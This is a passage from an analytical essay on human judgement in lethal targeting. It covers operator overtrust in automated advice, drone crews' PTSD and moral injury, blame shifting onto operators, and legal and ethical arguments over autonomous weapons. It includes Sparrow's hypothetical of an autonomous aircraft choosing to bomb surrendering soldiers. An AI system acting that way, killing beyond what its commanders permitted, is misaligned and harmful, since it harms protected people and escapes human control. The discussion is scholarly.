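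**Showing uncertainty.** A display might show whether a label is 60% or 99% likely to be correct, so that operators know where to concentrate their checking. The experiments support this only indirectly. Cadets paid attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, but that was a general description, not an estimate for each aircraft. A general warning may do little. Holbrook and colleagues' robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they still deferred to it in most disagreements. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

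The confidence estimate also has to be accurate, and software cannot warn operators about sources of uncertainty that its designers left out of the calculation. The Tornado met all of the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so an estimate based on those criteria might well have shown high confidence.

Judging before seeing the machine's answer makes operators assess the evidence for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to think before accepting advice reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. They suggest that having people deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request, might also help in decisions about killing.

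Their own results show that judging first does not always prevent deference. Participants in all the experiments described here judged first, and the drone participants still reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed. They might have deferred even more if they had heard the robot first, but none of the experiments tested this. Judging first also takes time, which a crew with ten seconds for each missile may not have.

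A disagreement would be more useful if it did more than give the operator a chance to back down. In the example of 1,000 nominations, the operator who checks everything disagrees with the machine 152 times, 80 times correctly and 72 times wrongly. A rule could block release in those cases until a second person with access to different information had reviewed them. The second person would examine 152 cases instead of 1,000, and might recover some of the 72 valid targets that the operator wrongly rejected. The rule would not catch the 20 errors that the first operator missed, because nobody would look at them again.

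When a person and a machine share a fault, they need better evidence from an outside source to correct it. After the Tornado's loss, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that a control authority check every aircraft's identification equipment again after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every kind of failure in that equipment set off a cockpit warning. With either measure, the crew might have learned of the fault before they flew back towards the battery. They could then have followed the procedures for returning without identification, although the inquiry found the instructions for doing so misleading.

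## Stress, moral injury and blame

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, killing two allies, did what the Army had trained it to do. A person who makes the final firing decision has to live with the result, even when faulty equipment caused most of the error. Surveys of drone crews give some idea of how this harms people, but they cover several conditions with different causes.

### Kinds of distress

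Suppose the crew above the road fires and destroys the truck. The pilot's heart pounds from acute stress for the next few minutes. Fatigue comes from weeks of changing shifts and poor sleep, and rest should relieve it. Burnout is more serious. The pilot feels used up at the end of each day and starts to doubt that the work matters.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) follows a traumatic event. A person with PTSD relives the event in memories or dreams, avoids reminders of it or feels numb, and stays on edge. The symptoms last more than a month and cause serious distress or disrupt work and relationships.

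Moral injury centres on guilt, shame or betrayal and does not require fear. A pilot who learns that a child was in the truck they hit may suffer it even if the attack followed every rule. A pilot who watched insurgents kill villagers but had no permission to fire may also suffer it. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found seven different themes in military researchers' definitions of moral injury, so it is hard to say how common it is.

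Surveys are least informative about stress at the moment of firing. The standard questionnaires cover the past week or month, and a crew that fires once in twelve shifts may have fired only once or twice in that time.

### How common distress is among drone crews

Much of the evidence comes from Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the U.S. Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares a 2010 paper survey of Predator and Reaper crews with an online survey two years later. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) scores PTSD differently. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers only crew members who had witnessed at least one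 traumatic event in real time.

Two other teams used medical records. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared Air Force drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan (Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center, *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, 2013). *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared enlisted drone operators with the Army's other enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014.

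| Source | Drone personnel | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2010 survey | 670 crew | 5% had a high PTSD score | 2% of non-combat airmen at the same installation |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2012 survey | 1,094 crew | 1.6% had a high PTSD score | 12–17% of soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan |
| Chappelle and colleagues, symptom pattern | 1,084 crew | 4.3% met the symptom criteria | 10–18% of personnel back from deployment |
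| *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* | 715 crew who had witnessed trauma | 6.15% met the symptom criteria | None |
| Otto and Webber | 709 pilots | 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or counselling cases per 1,000 person-years | 15.9 among 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 Army operators | 3.3% had a PTSD diagnosis | 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |

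The 1.6% and 4.3% almost certainly come from the same survey, scored in two ways. The two samples are nearly the same size and almost identical in make-up, and each includes 222 people aged 18 to 25. The lower figure counts people who scored at least 50 out of 85 on a PTSD questionnaire. The higher figure counts anyone who reported the required combination of symptoms at a moderate level or worse, which some people did with a score of 37.

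In Otto and Webber's raw data, the rate of mental health problems was 57% higher among drone pilots than among pilots of crewed aircraft. But the drone pilots had also deployed more often, and 27% of them had an earlier mental health record, against 16% of the others. After adjustment for these differences and for age and length of service, the drone pilots' rate was only 10% higher, with a confidence interval from 10% lower to 50% higher. This result is compatible with no difference or a fairly large one.

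Most of those drone pilots had previously flown crewed aircraft on deployment, and only 82 of the 709 had flown only drones and never deployed. The result is therefore weak evidence about people whose only experience of war is on a screen. Such people may be more typical, since about three-quarters of the crew members in Chappelle and colleagues' sample had no combat experience before they joined drone operations.

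Medical records also miss people who avoid doctors. The Air Force grounds pilots who receive a mental health diagnosis, and they typically have to be free of symptoms and medication for six months to a year before applying to fly again. Fewer than 1% of drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their records, but 4.3% reported matching symptoms in an anonymous survey. Concealment may not explain the whole gap, because some people who report matching symptoms on a questionnaire would not be diagnosed with PTSD. The grounding rule affects both groups of pilots, so it should distort comparisons between them less than comparisons between pilots and other airmen.

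Results for pilots may not hold for the rest of the crew. In Air Force medical records from October 2003 to June 2019, drone sensor operators and mission coordinators had a 32% higher rate of PTSD diagnoses than airmen in other jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments. Drone pilots had a lower rate than those airmen. The difference might arise because the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target until the missile hits, but it might also arise because pilots go through stricter selection and have more to lose from a diagnosis.

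Nelson and colleagues found that Army drone operators had a 34% lower risk of a PTSD diagnosis than other soldiers, after adjusting for recent combat and other factors. However, doctors were 35% less likely to screen the operators, and those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers. The records don't show who had fired a weapon or watched someone die, and much of the Army's drone work is reconnaissance.

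Overall, drone crews seem to have less PTSD than troops who return from ground combat. Whether they have more than other aircrew is unclear.

### What shift work explains and what killing explains

Chappelle's team asked crews to name their three main sources of stress. In 2012, the sources that led to high stress were too few staff, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. The team reports that nobody listed combat or firing weapons as a top stressor.

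This is good evidence about everyday stress, but the question is better at identifying constant problems than rare ones. A pilot who works nights every month and has fired twice in two years may well name the night shifts rather than the attacks, even if one attack still causes nightmares.

Working more than 50 hours a week roughly doubled the odds of high general distress, as did spending more than two years in the job. Chappelle and colleagues report a similar effect for evening and night shifts, but they seem to have included about 350 people on eight- or twelve-hour day shifts, whom the other paper on the same survey lists separately. The comparison may be between an ordinary working day and any operational shift, so it cannot show that working at night causes the distress.

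Long hours also predicted PTSD symptoms, but that doesn't rule out killing as a cause, because someone who works 60 hours a week sees 50% more combat than someone who works 40. The PTSD questionnaire also includes problems that a tired person would report anyway, such as poor sleep, irritability and difficulty concentrating. Crew members commonly reported these problems whether or not they met the PTSD criteria. Those who met the criteria also commonly reported disturbing memories of a military experience, which shift work alone would not produce.

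The 2019 survey of 715 crew members, reported in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, is more useful because it measured working hours and combat events together. People who worked at least 51 hours a week had higher odds of meeting the PTSD symptom criteria. So did those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders or felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. It made no difference whether the crew had expected the risk to bystanders.

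In August 2026, Colon Rivera and colleagues reported a similar pattern among about 370 Air Force drone personnel. They examined how 16 kinds of event related to three forms of moral injury: witnessing wrongdoing, doing wrong oneself, and feeling betrayed. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links to moral injury, especially to witnessing wrongdoing.

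Part of this link may come from the wording of the questions. Respondents to the moral injury scale report whether they have experienced things they consider wrong, and someone who has watched a civilian die is likely to say yes. The scale was not designed to measure how much they suffer afterwards. The survey also took all its measurements at one time, so the presentation's description of such events as a "powerful driver" of moral injury goes further than the data support.

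The two explanations probably apply to different conditions. Working hours and staffing seem to account for much of the fatigue and general distress, while harm to bystanders is more closely tied to PTSD symptoms and moral injury. None of these surveys shows that killing an enemy fighter without hurting bystanders has a comparable effect.

### Does distance make killing easy?

Some people argue that distance makes killing easier. Nelson and colleagues describe one version of this argument, in which operators gradually come to treat people on a screen like figures in a video game. The lower PTSD rates among drone crews seem to fit this argument, but they may also reflect the crews' safety, since personal danger is itself a cause of PTSD and a crew in Nevada is not under fire. Safe crews could have less PTSD and still find killing very hard.

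Distance from the target is also a poor guide to what a crew sees. A fighter pilot may be much nearer than a Reaper crew but leave before the smoke clears. In Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Otto writes that drone pilots may "stare at the same piece of ground for days" and then witness the carnage. A crew that has watched a man play with his children for a week knows more about him than most artillery crews know about the people they kill. *The Distance Paradox*, a Royal Air Force journal article, calls this closeness "visual intimacy" and discusses how it can make targets human again to the people who watch them.

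Ukrainian drone pilots work much closer to the front. *Never look at the face* (Terajima, 2026) reports interviews with six former pilots. Dmytro Havinskyi, who had also served in the infantry, called the video a filter that made killing easier to process. Serhii, 26, said that the screen had spared him the screams and the smell of corpses. Mariia, 28, called killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and described her excitement as psychological protection.

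The same people also described how killing affected them even through a screen. Havinskyi avoided looking at soldiers' faces in case they stayed with him for life, and he still felt something was "lingering somewhere inside me". Serhii thinks he killed about 130 people and sometimes compares that number with the 300 to 400 who live in his home village. Peter Lee, who has studied British Reaper crews, told Terajima that the effects may appear only years later.

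Interviews with six people who agreed to talk to a journalist cannot show how common any of this is. The six were also defending their own country from invasion, and people who believe a killing was right may be less prone to moral injury. The nearest clinical figure comes from *Clinician Assessed Rates of PTSD and Complex PTSD in a Medical‐Rehabilitation Sample*, which gives a rate of 67.4% among Ukrainian soldiers in medical rehabilitation. That study was not about drone pilots, and the researchers warn that the rate does not apply to the armed forces as a whole.

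The crew watching the truck would find Havinskyi's rule hard to follow, because they have to look closely at the people inside to work out who they are, and later to see whom the missile killed. Looking away might protect the crew, but it would also remove much of the reason for having a person decide.

### Responsibility without control

Some researchers suspect that people suffer most when they feel responsible for an outcome they can't change. This would matter a great deal when the operator's role is to veto a shot, since someone with a few seconds to stop it may be held responsible for the result without having had a real chance to prevent it.

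Decent evidence links a sense of responsibility to distress. Drone crews who felt partly responsible for harm to bystanders had more PTSD symptoms. Chappelle and colleagues also cite a study of more than 2,700 American soldiers, in which those who saw themselves as responsible for killing had more symptoms. But distress may also lead people to blame themselves more.

There is much less evidence about control. None of these surveys compared people who could have prevented a death with people who could not. Crew members who watched enemy forces kill bystanders may have felt helpless, but seeing the killings might be enough to explain their symptoms. Hancock's experiment came closest to a direct test. His pilots reported no more workload when the computer fired than when they fired themselves, but workload differs from distress.

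Researchers could test this better by asking crews, after real attacks, how responsible they felt and what they could have done differently. Under the hypothesis, distress would be highest among those who felt very responsible and had few options. If it were just as high among those who felt very responsible but had many options, responsibility alone would be enough to explain it.

### The moral crumple zone

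*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the public and the press may blame the nearest person for the failure of a whole system, even though that person had limited control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But a relief valve had stuck open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error". A presidential commission identified wider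 problems but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, and she was the one who faced possible criminal charges. An operator with a veto over an automatic weapon has much the same job.

The Patriot crew could have become a moral crumple zone, because it fired the missile but other people had chosen the classification criteria and written the training. Yet the British inquiry did not simply blame the crew. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, even though they had more time and better information than the Patriot crew.

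Elish's cases show that operators can end up with the blame, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. Military inquiries may do the opposite and spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held responsible for the deaths, which is a problem for the law as much as for the crew. Whether blame is fair depends on what the operator could have known and done at the time. A pilot who sees children climb into a truck and then fires at it is not in a moral crumple zone, however much automation the aircraft has.

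### Does automation relieve the operator?

If long hours and short staffing cause much of crews' distress, automating more of the flying and surveillance ought to help. A crew could hand over a quiet orbit to software and rest. Software that monitored a road overnight might also spare crews some of the long observation that makes a target familiar to them.

The opposing argument is that automation takes over the dull work but not the killing, so each person takes part in more attacks. A crew that fires about once in twelve shifts with one aircraft would fire about once in three if automation let it supervise four. A quarter as many people would then carry out the same total number of attacks. Since PTSD symptoms rose with the number of bystander deaths people had witnessed or felt responsible for, this could leave a small group with a heavy burden.

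A pilot who starts watching only two minutes before the shot will feel less attached to the truck's driver, but will also have less reason to be sure afterwards that the decision was right.

Having someone else deal with the aftermath of a strike may only shift the distress to that person. Intelligence analysts who support remote operations don't fire weapons, but Tennies (2019) writes that almost a quarter of them suffer mental health injuries, and that some former analysts reported insomnia, depression or nightmares up to three years after leaving the military.

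No study described here compares crews before and after such automation, so the evidence about its effect on them is indirect. The effect probably depends mostly on how commanders use the time it saves. Crews should benefit if commanders shorten shifts, but if commanders give each crew more aircraft, the crew may be just as tired and kill more often.

### Support for crews

Between the 2010 and 2012 surveys, the Air Force placed psychologists with top-secret clearances in drone units so that crews could discuss their missions with someone allowed to hear about them. Some units also redistributed work and made shifts more predictable. The share of crew members with high distress fell from about 20% to 11% over the same period.

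Chappelle and colleagues say only that these changes may have contributed. That caution is fair, because researchers handed out the first survey in person and ran the second online, with no comparison group. The share of respondents with more than two years in the job also fell, from 64% in 2010 to 42% in 2012. If more than two years in the job doubles the risk, that change alone would lower a rate of 20% to about 17%, which would explain roughly a third of the improvement.

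Support from leaders may reduce the sense of betrayal that is one part of moral injury. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that people who felt supported by their leaders reported less betrayal. Support less consistently weakened the link between harm to non-combatants and moral injury, and sometimes did not weaken it at all. They recommend special debriefings after harm to non-combatants and training for leaders, but they did not test either. The Air Force uses Human Performance Teams to reduce stress among crews. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* considers how chaplains can help with moral injury, drawing on testimony and earlier research rather than a trial.

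Veterans' advocates want the Defense Department to study PTSD, moral injury and burnout among remote crews, and whether those crews get enough support. The Special Operations Association of America describes such a study in *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

Reducing crews' hours has the best evidence, since long hours predicted distress or PTSD symptoms in every Chappelle survey that tested them. Helping crews after an attack that harms bystanders is a sensible second priority, although nobody has shown which kind of help works. Crews may be more willing to accept counselling than a diagnosis because, as Otto and Webber explain, counselling does not pose the same threat to a pilot's career.

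## Do law and morality require a person to decide?

The final firing decision harms some of the people who make it, so armed forces need a good reason to ask it of them. Supporters of a human decision argue that nobody can follow the law of war without human judgement. They also argue, on moral grounds, that someone must be answerable for each death and that nobody should die because a machine decided it.

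### The legal argument

The legal argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and call off an attack if the facts change.
2. These duties take judgement in context.
3. Only people can exercise that judgement.
4. A person must therefore decide at the moment of release.

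Hardly anyone disputes the duties themselves, which appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates them to follow the law of war (quoted in Mitchell Institute, 2024).

The need for judgement is clearest when a civilian may have joined the fighting. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Peter Asaro (2012) warns against treating the distinction between civilians and combatants as a sorting rule. Under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection only if their act meets three tests. It must be likely to harm a side's military operations or hurt protected people, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. A truck driver taking shells to a mortar that is firing probably meets all three tests,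 while one selling bread to its crew probably does not cause harm directly, yet the two trucks may look identical from above.

The rule on weighing civilian harm is no easier to apply. Christof Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the United Nations, notes that lawyers interpret it through ideas such as "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable commander would do. The value of a target also changes during a battle, and so does the amount of civilian harm the law allows.

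But some attacks need much less judgement than others. Heyns thinks that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but that the same weapon might fail to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. The argument is therefore much stronger for the truck on the road than for a missile flying at a ship.

### Could a machine judge better than a person?

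The roboticist Ronald Arkin rejects the claim that only people can apply the law. He argues that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. That standard is lower than perfection, possibly much lower.

Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that turns the law and the rules of engagement into constraints and blocks any action that would break them. According to IEEE Spectrum, robots with such software might risk themselves to protect civilians, avoid acting out of anger, and combine more information faster than a person could. They could also report crimes by the soldiers beside them. This might matter a good deal, since the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

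The most persuasive of these advantages is that a robot doesn't need to shoot to protect itself. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once to stay alive. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. This would not help much with the truck, though, because its occupants may be insurgents who never shoot at the aircraft.

Like the Canadian interlock, the governor can only check a proposed attack against the rules. It depends on other software for the hard task of recognising that the bread seller is a civilian.

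People make such mistakes too. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The officers on the Vincennes fell short of that ideal when they believed a climbing airliner was descending. Marta Bo (2025) replies that comparing humans with autonomous weapons is misleading, and she disputes that the weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy. A fairer comparison would be between a machine acting alone and a person advised by the same machine. Both would then have the advantages in sensing and calculation that Arkin lists, and only the advantages in temperament and self-sacrifice would favour the machine acting alone.

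Arkin's thesis is partly a forecast, because it relies on advances he expects. The claim that no machine could ever do this is also a forecast, and a risky one to write into law. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warns that the pace of change is a major problem for any rule based on what machines can do today. Heyns puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons and asks them to justify each specific use. This seems right, because it leaves the question open to evidence without making civilians bear the risk in the meantime.

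### Ramos's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing a time when his own failed. In August 2009, he was twenty hours into a firefight, leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

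Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where little can confuse the sensors. He rejects them for close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from behaviour and context. In his view, AI "computes; it does not judge", and more data or computing power will not change that.

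The incident gives little support to this conclusion. An experienced leader had air support, a radio and elite troops, and he still got it wrong. Ramos admits that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. The three sources may also have been less independent than they seemed, because men who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to see one. A machine without this expectation might therefore have been useful.

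His general argument is also more about how computers work than how often they are wrong. A system that compares pixels with learned patterns could misjudge the child more or less often than a soldier does, and only testing could show which. The essay makes a better case for having AI advise the person who decides. It also gives an example of accountability in practice, since the wounded men's commander knew within moments who had made the decision.

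### Could a commander judge earlier?

The law could require human judgement without requiring a person to exercise it at release. A US Army War College monograph (January 2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement, including the decision about when, where and how to use an autonomous weapon, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) also argue in *Out of the Loop* that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as such.

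Whether early judgement is good enough depends mainly on how quickly the facts can change. Suppose a commander checks that a road is clear of civilians, and civilian vehicles use it at random, about one every 20 minutes. The chance that at least one arrives is about 10% within two minutes and 95% within an hour. On a stretch of sea where a civilian vessel passes once every 50 hours on average, the chance within an hour is 2%.

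When the weapon attacked, the commander's judgement about the sea would probably still be sound, but the judgement about the road would probably be out of date. The duty to call off an attack when the facts change is hard to meet if nobody is watching. Software that can cancel an attack but not start one could help meet that duty by stopping the missile if a bus appeared, and a person would still make the decision to kill.

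Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for obeying the law of war. It objects that the American directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement without defining what is appropriate or who decides. The same objection applies to the idea that a commander can exercise this judgement in advance. Without a limit on time and area, a commander could claim that a single judgement covered a whole province for a month.

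Asaro makes a different legal argument, which would hold even if machines became excellent judges. He thinks the law of war already implies that a human must decide to use lethal force, so a killing is arbitrary if a machine makes that decision. Heyns connects this with an old treaty rule that combatants must have a person in command. That rule seems to require a commander but not a person firing every weapon. Governments are still negotiating whether to adopt an explicit requirement, so Asaro's reading is not settled law.

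### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try for this war crime. His argument is:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
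2. The candidates for an autonomous weapon's killings are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly be held responsible.
4. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow gives two reasons for requiring a responsible person. First, courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. Second, a side that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

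The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly. If it also learns from experience, they could not predict its choices, just as parents cannot predict those of their grown children. Sparrow argues that punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would move us to pity.

Of those who might be held responsible, the commander is the hardest to rule out. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and remains responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning applies to existing weapons. But he argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the commander controls the result, until blaming the commander becomes unfair. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to act outside their commanders' control but don't understand enough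 to be blamed for what they do.

Many writers reply that those who deploy a weapon remain answerable for it. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility across the military chain of command rather than in one person. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Heyns takes the responsibility gap seriously and suggests that states could narrow it by naming a responsible person before each use, fitting recording devices, and reviewing the footage after every killing.

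These replies can be put as a dilemma for Sparrow. If tests show that a weapon behaves predictably, the commander has about as much control over it as over artillery and is responsible in the same way. If it behaves unpredictably, the commander is responsible for having released it at all, just as a person who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame even though the dog chose which child to bite.

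Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong people once in 1,000 uses, and a commander who knows this sends it out after taking every reasonable precaution. When the mistake happens, nobody may be guilty of a crime. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them, and Heyns doubts that many commanders will understand the programming well enough for that rule to apply. But an honest human mistake, such as the one on the Vincennes, can also leave nobody guilty of a crime.

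In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz argues that responsibility is a relation between people, in which those who use force answer to those it affects, and that a lawful act may still be unethical. This is a reason to look beyond legal liability, since a state can compensate a dead farmer's family without anyone explaining to them why he died. The lack of an explanation is a serious loss, although families often don't get one after drone strikes with a human in the loop either.

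Sparrow himself thinks human approval would avoid the problem only temporarily, because he expects military pressure to remove it. He also points out that if a pilot approves a target because of an AI's mistaken analysis, it is again unclear who is responsible. Approval guarantees a record of who made the decision, but, as with the moral crumple zone, that person may not deserve the blame.

Current weapons are far from Sparrow's imagined aircraft, as a recent case shows. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine in what news reports called a fully autonomous attack. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubts that description. The drone's makers had designed it to recognise propane tanks, and someone had launched it towards a particular petrol station. By Sparrow's account of artillery, the people who chose that target are responsible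 for the deaths.

### Dignity and the decision to kill

Heyns goes on to suppose that autonomous weapons obey the law and save lives overall. It might still be wrong, he argues, to let machines decide whom to kill and when. If it is, the weapons' technical quality is irrelevant. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Killing a person is acceptable only if another person has considered the decision and taken on its moral weight.
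2. When an autonomous weapon selects someone, nobody has considered whether to kill that person.
3. Autonomous weapons should therefore not kill people, even if they make fewer mistakes.

Heyns supports the need for human consideration by pointing out that people let machines call the lines in tennis but not decide court cases, and that legal systems avoid trying defendants in their absence. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he told the Human Rights Council, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. The argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. A soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy can still choose not to, and Heyns fears that machines built to meet the legal minimum would lack this capacity for mercy.

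The most obvious objection is that much of ordinary warfare fails the same test. A gunner who shells a ridge doesn't know who is there and hasn't considered them as individuals. In a later paper, Sparrow objects that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that the supposed difference between these weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. If shelling people shows them no more respect than using an autonomous weapon against them, anyone who opposes autonomous weapons for this reason should also oppose shelling.

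Landmines are a weaker example for this objection because Heyns condemns them, and says the lack of a human decision was among the reasons for banning them. Sparrow similarly objects in his 2007 paper that nobody who lays an anti-personnel mine takes responsibility for who it kills. But in the Jacobin interview he says it is hard to get too worried about anti-tank mines that can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor. Yet a tank has a crew, and nobody considers whether to kill them either. If dignity requires a decision about each person, it is unclear why it should matter that the crew are in an armoured vehicle.

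A defender could answer that the gunner at least decides to attack this ridge now. That decision covers whoever is there, even though the gunner can't name them. An autonomous weapon that searches a valley for an hour may kill someone who was nowhere near the valley when the commander launched the weapon. This difference in time and area is real, but it shrinks as the search becomes shorter and narrower, and it does not show that a machine's choice is wrong in itself.

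Some versions of the argument also forbid more than others. Heyns wants "a human being somewhere" to take the decision to use lethal force, and a commander might meet that requirement at launch. Asaro wants an informed human decision "in each and every use of force", which would rule out delegation entirely and probably also arrangements in which a person can only veto the weapon's decision.

Heller's objection about idealised humans also applies here. In one version of the dignity argument he describes, the person who kills must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. A drone crew in Nevada faces very little physical risk, and at least one Ukrainian drone pilot has described killing as a joy. If respecting the victim requires a killer who reflects on the killing and is burdened by it, many human decisions to kill do not meet that requirement.

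*Crimes of Dispassion* shifts the objection from machines to systematic killing, which has accompanied colonial wars and genocide. This version of the objection avoids the problem of the single shell. It would also apply to an office where people approve hundreds of nominated targets a day, so adding a human to the system would not answer the objection.

Dignity arguments apply only to weapons that kill people, because destroying an incoming missile violates no one's dignity. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons specifically. This narrower ban fits the dignity argument well, but it would not protect a tank crew from an autonomous anti-tank weapon.

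### A better machine and a tossed coin

Two thought experiments help to separate these arguments. In the first, the best human crew kills the wrong people in 20 out of 1,000 attacks, while a machine does so in only 5.

The legal argument fails in this case because it favoured people on the assumption that they would apply the law better than machines, and here they apply it worse. Heyns reports a suggestion that armed forces might have a duty to use the machine, just as some human rights groups want them to use precise bombs where they have them. Only Asaro's reading, in which the law requires a human decision whatever the results, would still forbid using the machine.

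The accountability argument still applies, but it is weaker. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the machine's five wrongful attacks, whereas some of the crew's 20 may involve negligence that a court could punish. But it would be strange to accept 15 more wrongful attacks just to have someone to punish. Deterrence can't justify them, since its purpose is to reduce the number of victims. The argument then rests on Sparrow's claim that victims deserve to have someone answer for their deaths.

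The dignity argument still holds in full, because Heyns designed it for this case. But anyone who treats it as overriding must tell the families of the people killed in those 15 extra attacks that a human decision mattered more than the lives of their relatives, who had dignity too. The argument is easier to accept as one consideration among several, which could be decisive when the machine's advantage is small.

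In the second thought experiment, an operator approves or rejects each target by tossing a coin. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. On average, the operator approves 500, of which 50 are wrong. The coin toss prevents half the wrong attacks and half the valid ones, as switching the software off every other day would, and 10% of the remaining attacks are still wrong.

| Argument | Does it still favour the person over the better machine? | Does it still favour having the coin-tosser over having nobody? |
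|---|---|---|
| Law | No, unless the law requires a human decision whatever the results | No, because nobody exercises judgement |
| Accountability | Yes, but weakly | Yes, because there is someone to blame |
| Dignity | Yes | No, because nobody considers the victim |

Accountability is the only remaining argument for having this operator. A court could easily identify the culprit, whose conduct was outrageous. Accountability alone is therefore a weak requirement, since a system can meet it fully and still protect nobody.

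The legal and dignity arguments do not support giving the decision to an operator who tosses a coin, because they are about judgement and deliberation, and a person's presence was only a means to those. Few operators would toss a coin, but many could end up using little more judgement than that. Asaro writes that a poorly trained person who has to confirm targets quickly from a list on a screen "may be no better than an automaton". Such conditions make human control nominal, however conscientious the operator is.

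### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey by the polling company Ipsos. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

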